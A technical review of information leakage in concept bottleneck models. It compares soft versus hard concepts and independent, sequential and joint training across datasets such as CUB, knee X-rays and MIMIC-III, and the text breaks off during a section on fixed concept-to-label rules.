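# Leakage in concept-based models: what each architectural remedy blocks and what it costs in accuracy

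## Concept bottleneck models and the discovery that they leak, 2020–2021

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first predicts named properties of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it might predict black wings and a hooked bill, and from these the species. This design is appealing because a person can check the predicted concepts and correct them. If the model predicts a bone spur in a knee X-ray and grades the arthritis as severe, a radiologist can look for the spur. If she finds only an imaging artefact, she can mark the spur as absent and see whether the grade changes.

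Researchers built such models for faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that works on any image network. It resizes one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept and adds a loss term that pulls each neuron towards the value a human annotator gave that concept. This layer is called the bottleneck because everything the network uses to predict the label has to pass through it. Within a year, two other groups had found that the layer also carries a good deal of information besides the concepts, which is called leakage. Many later designs try either to stop leakage or to move it somewhere it does less damage.

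### Two predictors and three ways to train them

The input is $x$, the true concepts are $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$, and the label is $y$. The *concept predictor* $g$ estimates the concepts from the input, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the *label predictor* $f$ predicts the label from those estimates, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The concept predictor is usually a large pretrained image network. The label predictor is small. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds and a three-layer network for knees.

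A concept such as "black wings" is either true or false, but the neuron that represents it outputs a real-valued score, which a sigmoid function can convert into a probability between 0 and 1. A model uses *soft* concepts if it passes the score or probability to the label predictor, and *hard* concepts if it first rounds that value to 0 or 1. Most findings about leakage depend on this distinction.

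Each training example comes with an input, its annotated concepts and its label. Given a loss $L_C$ for concept errors and a loss $L_Y$ for label errors, there are three natural ways to fit the two predictors:

- *Independent training* fits them separately. The concept predictor minimises $L_C(g(x), c)$, and the label predictor minimises $L_Y(f(c), y)$ on the true concepts. The two meet only at test time, when $f$ receives $g(x)$ in place of $c$.
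- *Sequential training* fits the same concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on its outputs, minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$.
- *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the label.

The joint model becomes an ordinary network trained without concept supervision as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and it approaches the sequential model as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Only joint training backpropagates the label loss into the concept predictor, so the concept values can shift in whatever direction improves label prediction.

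Koh and colleagues tried all three on two datasets that the field has used ever since. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which crowdworkers had annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Because the annotations were rather noisy, the team took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. As a result, every training photograph of a species has the same concept values, even when the bird in the photograph looks different. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten graded clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a four-level severity grade as the label. Its concept values are specific to each knee.

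| Training method | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error rate | Bird concepts, average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee X-ray task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by about six and a half percentage points when the two predictors were trained separately, and joint training recovered most of that loss. Koh and colleagues explained the gain by noting that the joint model may modify the concepts to suit the task. In hindsight, this nearly describes leakage, but the usual check of concept accuracy did not reveal a problem, since the joint model's concepts were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the other models'.

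### What happened when someone corrected the concepts

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues simulated a cooperative expert by taking the true values from the annotations. In the knee task, they substituted these values directly, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on held-out data. Two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

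Correcting concepts was harder for the bird data, because the label predictors of the sequential and joint models took raw scores as input, and these have no "true" value to copy in. The team set each corrected score to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and the 95th if it was present. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, in random order and only for body parts visible in the photograph. They still called the results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

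Correcting concepts changed the ranking of the three training methods. On the knee task, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but the best once all ten concepts were corrected. This is because its label predictor was trained on true concepts, so each correction moves its input closer to its training data. The other two label predictors were trained on predicted concepts, which have a different distribution. The independent model also gained the most on birds. The joint model, which was the most accurate of the three before corrections, did not improve with them.

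Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly to blame, so they retrained the joint bird model with probabilities instead of raw scores. Corrections then worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They also trained a joint model on the knee data with a very small concept weight, $\lambda = 0.01$, and correcting its concepts made the label predictions slightly worse. Swapping the three-layer label predictor for a linear one made corrections less effective even in the independent model, and they said they did not know why. They concluded that label accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how a model will respond to corrections.

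### Completeness and leakage, defined

Two definitions based on mutual information make it possible to say what went wrong. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the same quantity when $C$ is already known.

A concept set is *complete* for a label if $I(Y;X \mid C) = 0$, meaning that someone who knows the true concepts would learn nothing more about the label from the image. It is *incomplete* if $I(Y;X \mid C) > 0$. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that the bottleneck design tacitly assumes completeness. This assumption seldom holds. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Zarlenga, 2026) treats incompleteness as the normal case, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a task will need.

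Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the true concept value carries. Zarlenga, following earlier work, separates two forms. A representation $\hat{C}_i$ leaks about the label if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

and it leaks about another concept $C_j$ if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

These inequalities are strong evidence of leakage. If the predicted value depended on the image only through the true concept, it could not contain more information about the label than the true concept does, because processing cannot add information. Any excess must have come from the image by a route other than the true concept. Leakage can also occur without any excess, because a poor concept predictor may lose a lot of information about the concept and pick up a little about the label, leaving the total under the threshold.

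Other papers use related definitions of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that soft concepts hold about the label once the hard concepts are known. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) avoids estimating information and instead measures how far a model's label accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts. This is easy to compute when the best predictor's accuracy is known, but it misses leakage in a model whose concept errors keep its accuracy below that level.

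### A worked example

Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "has fur" and "has a tail". Every animal in the data has both, so the true concepts are always (1, 1) and can't distinguish the species. Suppose the concept predictor gives cats the scores (0.9, 0.8) and dogs (0.8, 0.9). All four scores round to 1, so a check of the concepts would find no errors. But the label predictor can still classify every animal correctly by subtracting the tail score from the fur score and predicting "cat" if the result is positive.

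With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the label contains one bit of information. The predicted score for "fur" provides all of that information and the true value provides none, so the leakage is one bit. Rounding the scores turns both animals into (1, 1), which removes the leak and lowers accuracy to 50%, the most that the true concept values allow.

Correcting a concept score can therefore make the model's prediction wrong. The dog scores 0.8 for fur, and a user who sees that it has fur sets the value to 1. The scores become (1, 0.9), the difference is now positive, and the model classifies the dog as a cat. The user's correction was true, but it overwrote information about the animal's class that the model had encoded in the fur score.

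*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that a model that responds badly to concept corrections has leaked, but that a good response doesn't rule out leakage. The paper's intervention score takes the accuracy of a label predictor trained separately on true concepts and subtracts the accuracy of the model under test once every concept has its true value. This comparison helps avoid blaming leakage when the label predictor was simply too weak, which is a real concern given Koh and colleagues' puzzling linear model. However, the score misses the leakage in the cats and dogs example. Once both concepts are corrected, the model can only guess, with 50% accuracy, and so can a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The score is therefore zero, even though a full bit leaks and the first correction is enough to change the model's prediction for a dog.

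### One concept that did the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model with only one concept performs as poorly as expected. For each of the ten clinical concepts and each training method, they trained a knee model with only that concept in its bottleneck. They compared the results with an "oracle", a label predictor that received the concept's true value.

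Depending on the concept, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The true value of the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80, but the joint model's version of it gave 0.44, about as good as the ordinary end-to-end network that Koh and colleagues had trained on these X-rays. Adding the other nine concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42. The single neuron, though named for a clinical concept, behaved much like a direct prediction of the grade, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the joint model has no concept bottleneck.

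With all ten true concepts, the oracle's error dropped to 0.16. The independent model uses the same label predictor, so its error is also 0.16 after someone has corrected every concept. With predicted concepts, its error was 0.44. The ten concepts therefore describe the grade well, and most of the error on this dataset comes from predicting them from the image.

Margeloiu and colleagues judged that the independent and sequential models performed much like the oracle and so did not leak. Their results support this less well for the sequential model, which matched the oracle on one concept and beat it on the other nine, by as much as 0.09, with all standard deviations below 0.01. The independent model also beat the oracle on six concepts, by at most 0.05. Part of this gap may not be leakage, because a single radiologist graded most of these concepts and a network's smooth predictions may average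 out some of the noise in those grades. Still, on the simplest account, the outputs of a concept predictor that has never trained on the label should not contain more information about the label than the true concepts do.

The same paper also draws evidence from saliency maps, which assign each part of a model's input a share of the credit for its output. It mainly uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank baseline to the actual input. Applied to the label predictors on CUB, this method shows which concepts each model relies on for which species. If the models used each concept as its name suggests, their maps should resemble the oracle's. The coefficient of determination with the oracle's maps was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model.

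Saliency maps show which parts of the photograph a concept predictor uses. Both the joint and the independent model used the whole bird to predict "wing pattern", and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". These maps became the best-known part of the paper, but they are harder to interpret than the one-concept test. Margeloiu and colleagues conceded that saliency methods may suit bottleneck models poorly. The independent model, in which they found no other fault, did as badly here as the joint one. Using the wrong pixels is also not leakage by the definitions above, since a concept predictor could use the entire bird and still output only the correct leg colour.

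The way CUB is annotated may also explain this. When every bird of a species has the same concept values, any feature that identifies the species also predicts leg colour, so a network can predict leg colour without locating the leg. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) tested this on chest X-rays. With concept labels assigned per class, the model used much the same pixels for every concept. With labels assigned per image, it used distinctly different pixels for each, although for a number of concepts these were still outside the region a clinician would mark. Better annotation is probably not a complete solution, because Raman, Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* that concept predictors use irrelevant parts of the input even when a concept always appears in the same place.

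### Concepts that should have been useless

Margeloiu and colleagues had left open the possibility that training the concept predictor without the label would prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that models that pass on soft concepts leak even when trained this way.

In their main experiment, the model classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset as odd or even, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The team removed every four and five from both the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts is always "no", and a label predictor that uses these true values can only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the model sequentially, so the concept predictor never encountered the odd-or-even task. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy using the concept predictor's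 two probabilities.

Information leaks because a network's probability that an image shows a four depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between fours and everything else. Images that are certainly not fours still lie at different distances from that boundary, so small differences in their probabilities carry information about their positions. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by computing the direction along which the images vary most (the first principal component). Position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the "four" output and −0.67 with the "five" output. This position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains more generally that the concept predictor projects the data onto a space with fewer dimensions, and that a projection preserves some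 of the data's structure even when this is unintended.

If that is right, the meaning of the concepts should hardly matter, and another test showed that it did not. The team divided the space of images with random planes and called each side of a plane a "concept". As they added more of these meaningless concepts, a label predictor given the soft versions approached the 99% accuracy of a network given the pixels directly. Predictors given the hard versions always did worse, but they also improved as concepts were added, which suggested early on that rounding might not fully stop leakage.

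Results on a small synthetic dataset depend heavily on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. The dataset has two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and always guessing the more common label gives about 60% accuracy.

| What the label predictor receives | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, squashed by a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, raw linear outputs | 95.9% |
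| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor had barely altered the data, so the 95.9% does not show that these concepts explain the label almost completely. The sigmoid distorts the geometry of the data more, so less information gets through. Koh and colleagues had attributed the extra error of their sigmoid bird model to harder optimisation. This result suggests a second possible reason, which is that the raw scores had been letting more information through.

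### Missing concepts, and concepts that mix

The parity test shows that leakage can occur even when the setup does not favour it. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a case that does favour it, because a concept the model needs is missing. They drew three independent numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ from a normal distribution centred on zero and gave the network seven features computed from them. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether at least two of them are.

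Without the third concept, the remaining two determine the label only when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the label depends entirely on the missing concept, and a model can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, and the concept set is half a bit short of completeness. (The paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, but this is a mistake, since its own label predictor scored 75% on the two true concepts.) A jointly trained model with only these two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy whenever the concept weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model's AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for the true concepts.

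The neurons for the other two concepts also encoded the missing one. The neuron for "$x$ is positive" alone predicted whether $z$ was positive with an AUC of 0.75, although $x$ and $z$ are independent and a neuron that encoded only its own concept would give 0.5. Raising $\lambda$ enough to discourage this leakage caused a large drop in label accuracy.

More surprisingly, leakage persisted when all three concepts were present. The set is then complete, so the model can predict the label without leaked information, yet each neuron still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. Completeness removes the main reason for leakage, but on this evidence it does not guarantee clean concepts, at least under joint training. The mixing also distorts the explanation read from the label predictor. All three concepts matter equally by construction, yet the fitted model gave "$x$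 is positive" more importance than it has in the true rule.

The team tried two existing remedies. The first was an extra unnamed neuron meant to absorb the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably. Its AUC for the third concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs, and in some runs it picked up the named concepts as well. The second, concept whitening, forces the concept representations to have zero correlation with each other, but each representation still contained information about other concepts. Uncorrelated representations can still be dependent, and the usual check reduces each concept's whole map of activations to one number. A small network could recover any of three digit concepts from any one of these maps with over 95% accuracy. In the same model, two concepts that were equally important to the task received weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

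Mahinpei and colleagues nevertheless regarded the gap between soft and hard concepts as a useful diagnostic, and did not recommend simply rounding every concept. If soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones, the concept set is probably wrong for the task, and an expert should revise it. On this reading, leakage points to a missing concept. In their example, a fruit shop's customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" predict sales no better than chance, but "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple" predict them perfectly.

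### The same problem with machine-made labels

All of these models needed people to annotate the concepts. More recent ones often take their concept labels from vision-language models instead, which are large networks trained on images together with text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) asked how this affects the quality of the concepts, including leakage, in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*

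Their measure extends the irrelevant-concept test. They rank the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They then train linear classifiers to predict the label from the first concept, the first two, and so on up to the full set. At each step, they train one classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier has a higher F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses), the difference counts as leakage; otherwise, the leakage for that step is zero. The leakage score is the average across all steps, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

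They applied it to synthetic images of coloured shapes (Shapes3d), to celebrity faces where the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes (CelebA), and to CUB. Every model had the same concept vocabulary.

| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or built-in annotation | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, asked yes-or-no questions | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
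| CLIP similarity, no further training (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarity, distilled into a new network (LF-CBM) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO detections (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The standard model with reference annotations leaked on all three datasets, four years after the first warnings. Machine labels led to much more leakage in some cases, especially on faces, where two of the four methods scored above 0.9. On CUB, however, the expert-labelled model leaked most. Debole and colleagues used fairly small vision-language models and acknowledged that bigger ones might annotate better, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

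The low leakage scores on CUB also need careful interpretation, because the score counts only label information in excess of what the true concepts would supply, and the 112 true attributes supply a great deal. The distilled CLIP model had a leakage score of 0.01 and identified species about as well as the expert-labelled model (an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.69), even though its concepts agreed far less with the annotations (a reported AUC of 0.25 against 0.91). A bottleneck can therefore score close to zero even when it contains a lot of label information that its concept names do not account for, as long as the true concepts would have supplied at least as much.

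## Binary concepts and separately trained stages

Leakage in the cats and dogs example required that the fur and tail scores differ between the species and that the label predictor learn what the difference meant. Rounding the scores removes the first condition, since both animals become (1, 1). Independent training removes the second, because the label predictor trains on the true concepts, which are (1, 1) for both animals, and so can't learn that a higher fur score means "cat". Many papers apply both safeguards at once and call the result a hard concept bottleneck model, which makes it difficult to tell what each one contributes.

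### What each safeguard blocks alone

Binarisation limits each concept to at most one bit, whereas a soft concept can hold as much information as its numerical precision allows. Binarisation also makes leakage easier to detect. If a rounded concept always matches its true value, it carries no extra information. Leakage can therefore only enter through concepts that are sometimes wrong, and an ordinary check of concept accuracy will find those. The same check can miss leakage in soft concepts, as it did with the scores for cats and dogs, which passed without an error.

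However, the one-bit limit applies to each concept separately. Eight binary concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code, and CUB has 112 concepts. Training both predictors jointly with a small concept weight $\lambda$ could therefore still lead the concept predictor to encode the species in eight binarised concepts, making those concepts less accurate. Rounding alone would not stop the joint loss from rewarding this.

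Independent training removes that incentive, because the label loss never reaches the concept predictor. It also prevents the label predictor from learning accidental codes, such as the one that let Mahinpei and colleagues' sequential model distinguish odd digits from even ones. But it does not limit what the concept values contain. The label predictor trains only on zeros and ones but receives scores such as 0.8 at test time, and its training did not determine how it responds to them. Extra information in those scores can therefore still change a prediction, although the label predictor could not have learned to use it.

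### How binary concepts can still carry extra information

Mahinpei and colleagues' random planes are one example of concepts that defeat both safeguards. Knowing which side of one plane an image lies on reveals little about its location, but twenty such answers together confine it to a small region, where images tend to share a label. Every answer can be correct, so the predicted values need not contain more information than the true values do. The problem is that the concept set's true values carry label information that no meaningful name accounts for. Rounding doesn't remove this information, and neither does independent training, because a label predictor can learn the link between region and label from the true values.

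Binary concepts can also leak information through mistakes that depend on the label. Suppose that every animal has a tail, but that cats often sit on theirs, so a concept predictor misses the tail on 40% of cats and 5% of dogs. A prediction of "no tail" is then always wrong, but it is good evidence for a cat. With equal numbers of each animal, a label predictor that answers "cat" when the predicted tail is missing and "dog" otherwise would be right 67.5% of the time, although the true concept allows only 50%. Sequential training would find this rule, but independent training would not, because it trains the label predictor on the true concept values, which include a tail for every animal.

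Independent training offers less protection when the concept predictor's mistakes agree with a rule that the label predictor has learned. Suppose that most hawks in a dataset have "hooked bill" marked as present, but that annotators missed it in some photographs. A label predictor trained on the true annotations still learns that a hooked bill suggests a hawk. If the concept predictor recognises hawks by their outline and reports a hooked bill for all of them, the reports that contradict the annotations improve the label predictions. This could partly explain why some of Margeloiu and colleagues' independent knee models beat a label predictor given the true concept.

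### A hard model that averages over samples

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined binary concepts with independent training and compared the result with the usual soft models. Their hard model doesn't round the concept probabilities at 0.5. It treats them as the odds of a set of coin flips, draws a binary value for every concept, and passes those values to the label predictor. It repeats this 200 times and averages the label predictions. If $f_y(c)$ is the probability that the label predictor assigns to label $y$ for binary concepts $c$, the average approximates

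$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^k} p(c \mid x)\, f_y(c).$$

The sum has $2^k$ terms, too many to compute for 112 concepts, so it is estimated by sampling. Averaging has an advantage over feeding in the probabilities directly because the label predictor receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the model's uncertainty about the concepts still affects the final answer.

It also means that the model is less "hard" than its name suggests, because each sample is binary but the average prediction still depends smoothly on the concept probabilities. For the cat with scores of 0.9 for fur and 0.8 for tail, the samples will be (1, 1) in 72% of cases, (1, 0) in 18%, (0, 1) in 8% and (0, 0) in 2%. For the dog, the shares of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are reversed. If the label predictor happened to predict "cat" for (1, 0), "dog" for (0, 1) and give each label a 50% probability otherwise, the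 average would be 55% "cat" for the cat and 45% for the dog. With enough samples, that difference would classify every animal correctly. The model's main protection is its independent training, which gives the label predictor no reason to treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) differently. Rounding at 0.5, which several later papers use, is the stricter form of binarisation.

Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB, with the same 112 concepts as Koh and colleagues, and on a dataset of their own built from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The task on the second dataset is to predict a patient's early warning score, a number from 0 to 15 that rises as vital signs depart from normal. Severe low blood pressure adds three points, for instance, and a mild fever adds one. The data cover 17,289 patients at 796,250 points in time, with 13 measurements as input. MIMIC-III has no concept annotations,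 so the team defined 22 concepts, such as "severe fever".

Havasi and colleagues consider both concept sets complete, so if a hard model does worse than a soft one here, a missing concept can't be the reason.

| Model | MIMIC-III, all concepts right | MIMIC-III, label accuracy | CUB, all concepts right | CUB, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
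| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |

Concept accuracy in this table is the share of cases in which the model predicts every concept correctly, a much stricter measure than average accuracy per concept. The joint bird model with $\lambda = 0.01$ predicted all 112 concepts correctly for only 0.1% of photographs, but it predicted the species correctly for 82.1%.

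At first sight, the bird results strongly favour binarisation. The hard model beats the soft independent and sequential models by about six points and comes within about three points of the best joint model, and its concepts are far better than those of any of these models. A version that predicts the concepts one after another does better still. The usual conclusion is that leakage damages soft concepts, and that hard concepts avoid this damage with a small loss of accuracy.

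### Why the bird results do not isolate binarisation

The soft and hard bird models differed in their label predictors and training length as well as their concepts. The soft models had a linear label predictor, following Koh and colleagues, and trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data). The hard model had a two-layer network with 200 hidden units and trained for 150 epochs. Either difference could raise label accuracy even if making the concepts binary had no effect.

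The concept accuracies show that these differences matter. In both the soft independent model and the hard model, the concept predictor is trained only to predict the true concepts, without using the label. Binarisation happens after this training, so it can't affect concept accuracy. The two models should therefore have about the same concept accuracy, but the soft model scores 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. Some difference in training must account for this gap, and the longer schedule is an obvious candidate. Better concept predictions would in turn explain much of the hard model's lead in label accuracy.

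Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to sequential and joint training, yet the soft independent model's concepts are about as inaccurate as those of the joint models with $\lambda$ of 1 or 0.1. This weakens the claim that leakage caused the soft models' poor concept accuracy. Only the collapse in concept accuracy at $\lambda = 0.01$ is clearly due to the label loss.

Concept errors in the bird data may also track the label. Koh and colleagues reported an average error of 3.4% per concept. If errors on the 112 concepts were independent, a model would get all of them right for about 2% of photographs. The soft independent model, which replicates theirs, did so for 48%. The errors must therefore be clustered, with nearly half the photographs having none and some having many. This would be expected if the concept predictor identifies the species and outputs its standard list of attributes,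 since every training photograph of a species has the same list. Confusing two species would then change many concepts at once, and even perfectly binary values would mostly encode the species the network had identified.

The comparison is fairer on MIMIC-III, where all models that don't sample concepts one after another trained for 20 epochs and the paper describes a single label predictor design. The hard, soft independent and soft sequential models also have the same concept accuracy, 38.7%. In label accuracy, the hard model beats the soft independent model by 0.7 points, so passing on sampled binary values instead of probabilities helped slightly. Training the label predictor on predicted concepts helped more, since the soft sequential model beats the soft independent one by 1.7 points. The hard model, which combines binary concepts with independent training, scores 1.0 point below the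 soft sequential model and 1.4 points below the best joint models.

Even those small gaps are probably not all leakage. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts can learn to rely less on the ones that the concept predictor tends to get wrong. This raises accuracy in a way few people would object to, and a label predictor trained on true concepts cannot learn to do it.

The results for corrected concepts also suggest that the most important safeguard is how the model is trained. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse. The hard model improved, and so did the soft independent model, which doesn't binarise its concepts.

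### Decision trees that show where leakage enters

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* separates the effects of the two safeguards more clearly, because its hard, independent and sequential models all share the same concept predictor. The hard models round each predicted concept to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The label predictor is either a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the concepts, or Entropy-Net, a neural network designed so that people can extract logical rules from it.

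The three datasets are Morpho-MNIST, which describes handwritten digits by properties such as thickness and slant; CUB with only 45 of its concepts; and intensive-care records used to predict whether a patient will survive. The concept sets are incomplete, so leakage can improve the accuracy of sequential models more than it could in Havasi and colleagues' experiments.

| Label predictor and training | Digits | CUB, 45 concepts | Intensive care |
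|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, hard | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Tree, soft independent | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Tree, soft sequential | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Entropy-Net, hard | 46.3% | 56.1% | 82.7% |
| Entropy-Net, soft independent | 45.1% | 53.7% | 82.6% |
| Entropy-Net, soft sequential | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The hard and independent models have identical accuracy when the label predictor is a decision tree. This is probably because a tree trained on zeros and ones places its thresholds halfway between them. A score of 0.8 then takes the same branch as a 1, so rounding the scores adds nothing to independent training.

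With Entropy-Net, rounding raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points compared with the soft independent model. Moving from independent to sequential training raised it by 7.2 points on digits, 11.5 on birds and 0.8 on intensive care data. As with the hospital records from MIMIC-III, most of the accuracy lost to the safeguards comes from training the label predictor on true concepts, and using binary values adds little to that loss.

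The paper's own method lets some leakage in, but only where a user can inspect it:

1. It trains a concept predictor, and separately trains a decision tree on the true concepts. The tree stops splitting when a branch would contain fewer than a set number of examples.
2. It adjusts the concept predictor's probabilities so that they match how often the concepts are actually present.
3. At the end of each branch, it tries to grow a small extra tree. Concepts that the branch has already used now appear as probabilities, and all others stay binary.
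4. It keeps the extra tree only if it can split the examples further under the same minimum size.

The original tree already contained every split that the binary concepts supported at that size, so a new split on a probability must use information that the binary value lacks. The information gain at that split, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the label, estimates the leakage in bits.

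In one example, the concepts can't distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so both species end up in the same branch. The extra tree separates them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is above 70%. A user can read this rule and decide whether to trust it, or ignore it and use the original tree. In a smaller digit experiment, only three of fifteen branches could be extended under sequential training. The largest leak, 0.23 bits, raised accuracy in its branch from 45% to 58%. When the probabilities came from a jointly trained concept predictor, the same branch leaked 0.97 bits and reached 81% accuracy.

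Confining the leakage also limits how much it improves accuracy. On CUB, the method reached 47.4%, barely above the hard tree's 46.5% and well below the sequential tree's 55.6%. On the digits, it reached 49.6% and outperformed the sequential tree. In intensive care, it reached 82.1%, between the hard and sequential trees. The paper acknowledges that the merged trees also become difficult to read on large datasets.

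### Averaging binary votes to keep uncertainty

Rounding discards the concept predictor's confidence along with any leaked codes. The predictor passes on a 1 whether it is 51% or 99% sure of a bone spur, although a doctor would want to know the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* proposes using Monte Carlo dropout to pass on uncertainty without the leak. Standard dropout switches off random neurons during training. Monte Carlo dropout also switches them off at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and averages the outputs.

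The paper compares averaging the probabilities from each run with rounding each run's output first, so that the final value is the share of runs that output "yes". The label predictor is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the most common label among the three training examples with the most similar concept values. The first four tests below use artificial clusters of points, and the last two repeat the odd-or-even digit task with the concepts "is a three" and "is a four".

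| Test | Soft | Hard | Averaged probabilities | Averaged votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 49.7% |
| Concept never present | 98.1% | 47.4% | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for one label | 99.5% | 48.6% | 99.8% | 59.5% |
| Concept impossible to determine for one label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Digits without threes and fours | 67.3% | 50.5% | 64.9% | 50.2% |
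| All digits | 64.2% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 59.8% |

Averaging probabilities barely reduces leakage, but averaging votes lowers accuracy to chance when the concepts should be useless. With all ten digits present, averaging votes gives about 60% accuracy. This is what two true concepts should allow, since they determine the answer for the two digits they name and the model has to guess for the other eight.

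The 95.2% result comes from a test in which every point with one of the two labels lies where the clusters for "concept present" and "concept absent" overlap, so the input doesn't determine the concept. The votes split for these points and agree for the others, and the classifier learns that a split vote indicates the overlapping label. A single binary value can't convey this because it doesn't show whether the votes were split.

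The paper counts this as a legitimate use of uncertainty. But the vote share contains much information about the label that the hard concept lacks, and a correction would destroy it. If someone looked up the true value for an ambiguous point and set the concept to 0 or 1, the point would look like one on which all runs had agreed, and the classifier would give it the wrong label. This is the same failure as in the cats and dogs example, although the user can at least understand what the vote share means. The tests use small artificial datasets and MNIST, so they provide little evidence of how often uncertainty correlates with the label in realistic images.

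### A fixed rule from concepts to labels

One way to keep the label predictor from learning codes is to replace it with something that isn't learned. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a fixed table that lists which concepts belong to which class. They asked GPT-4 for five visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak, and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". A class's score is the sum of the probabilities of its listed concepts, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

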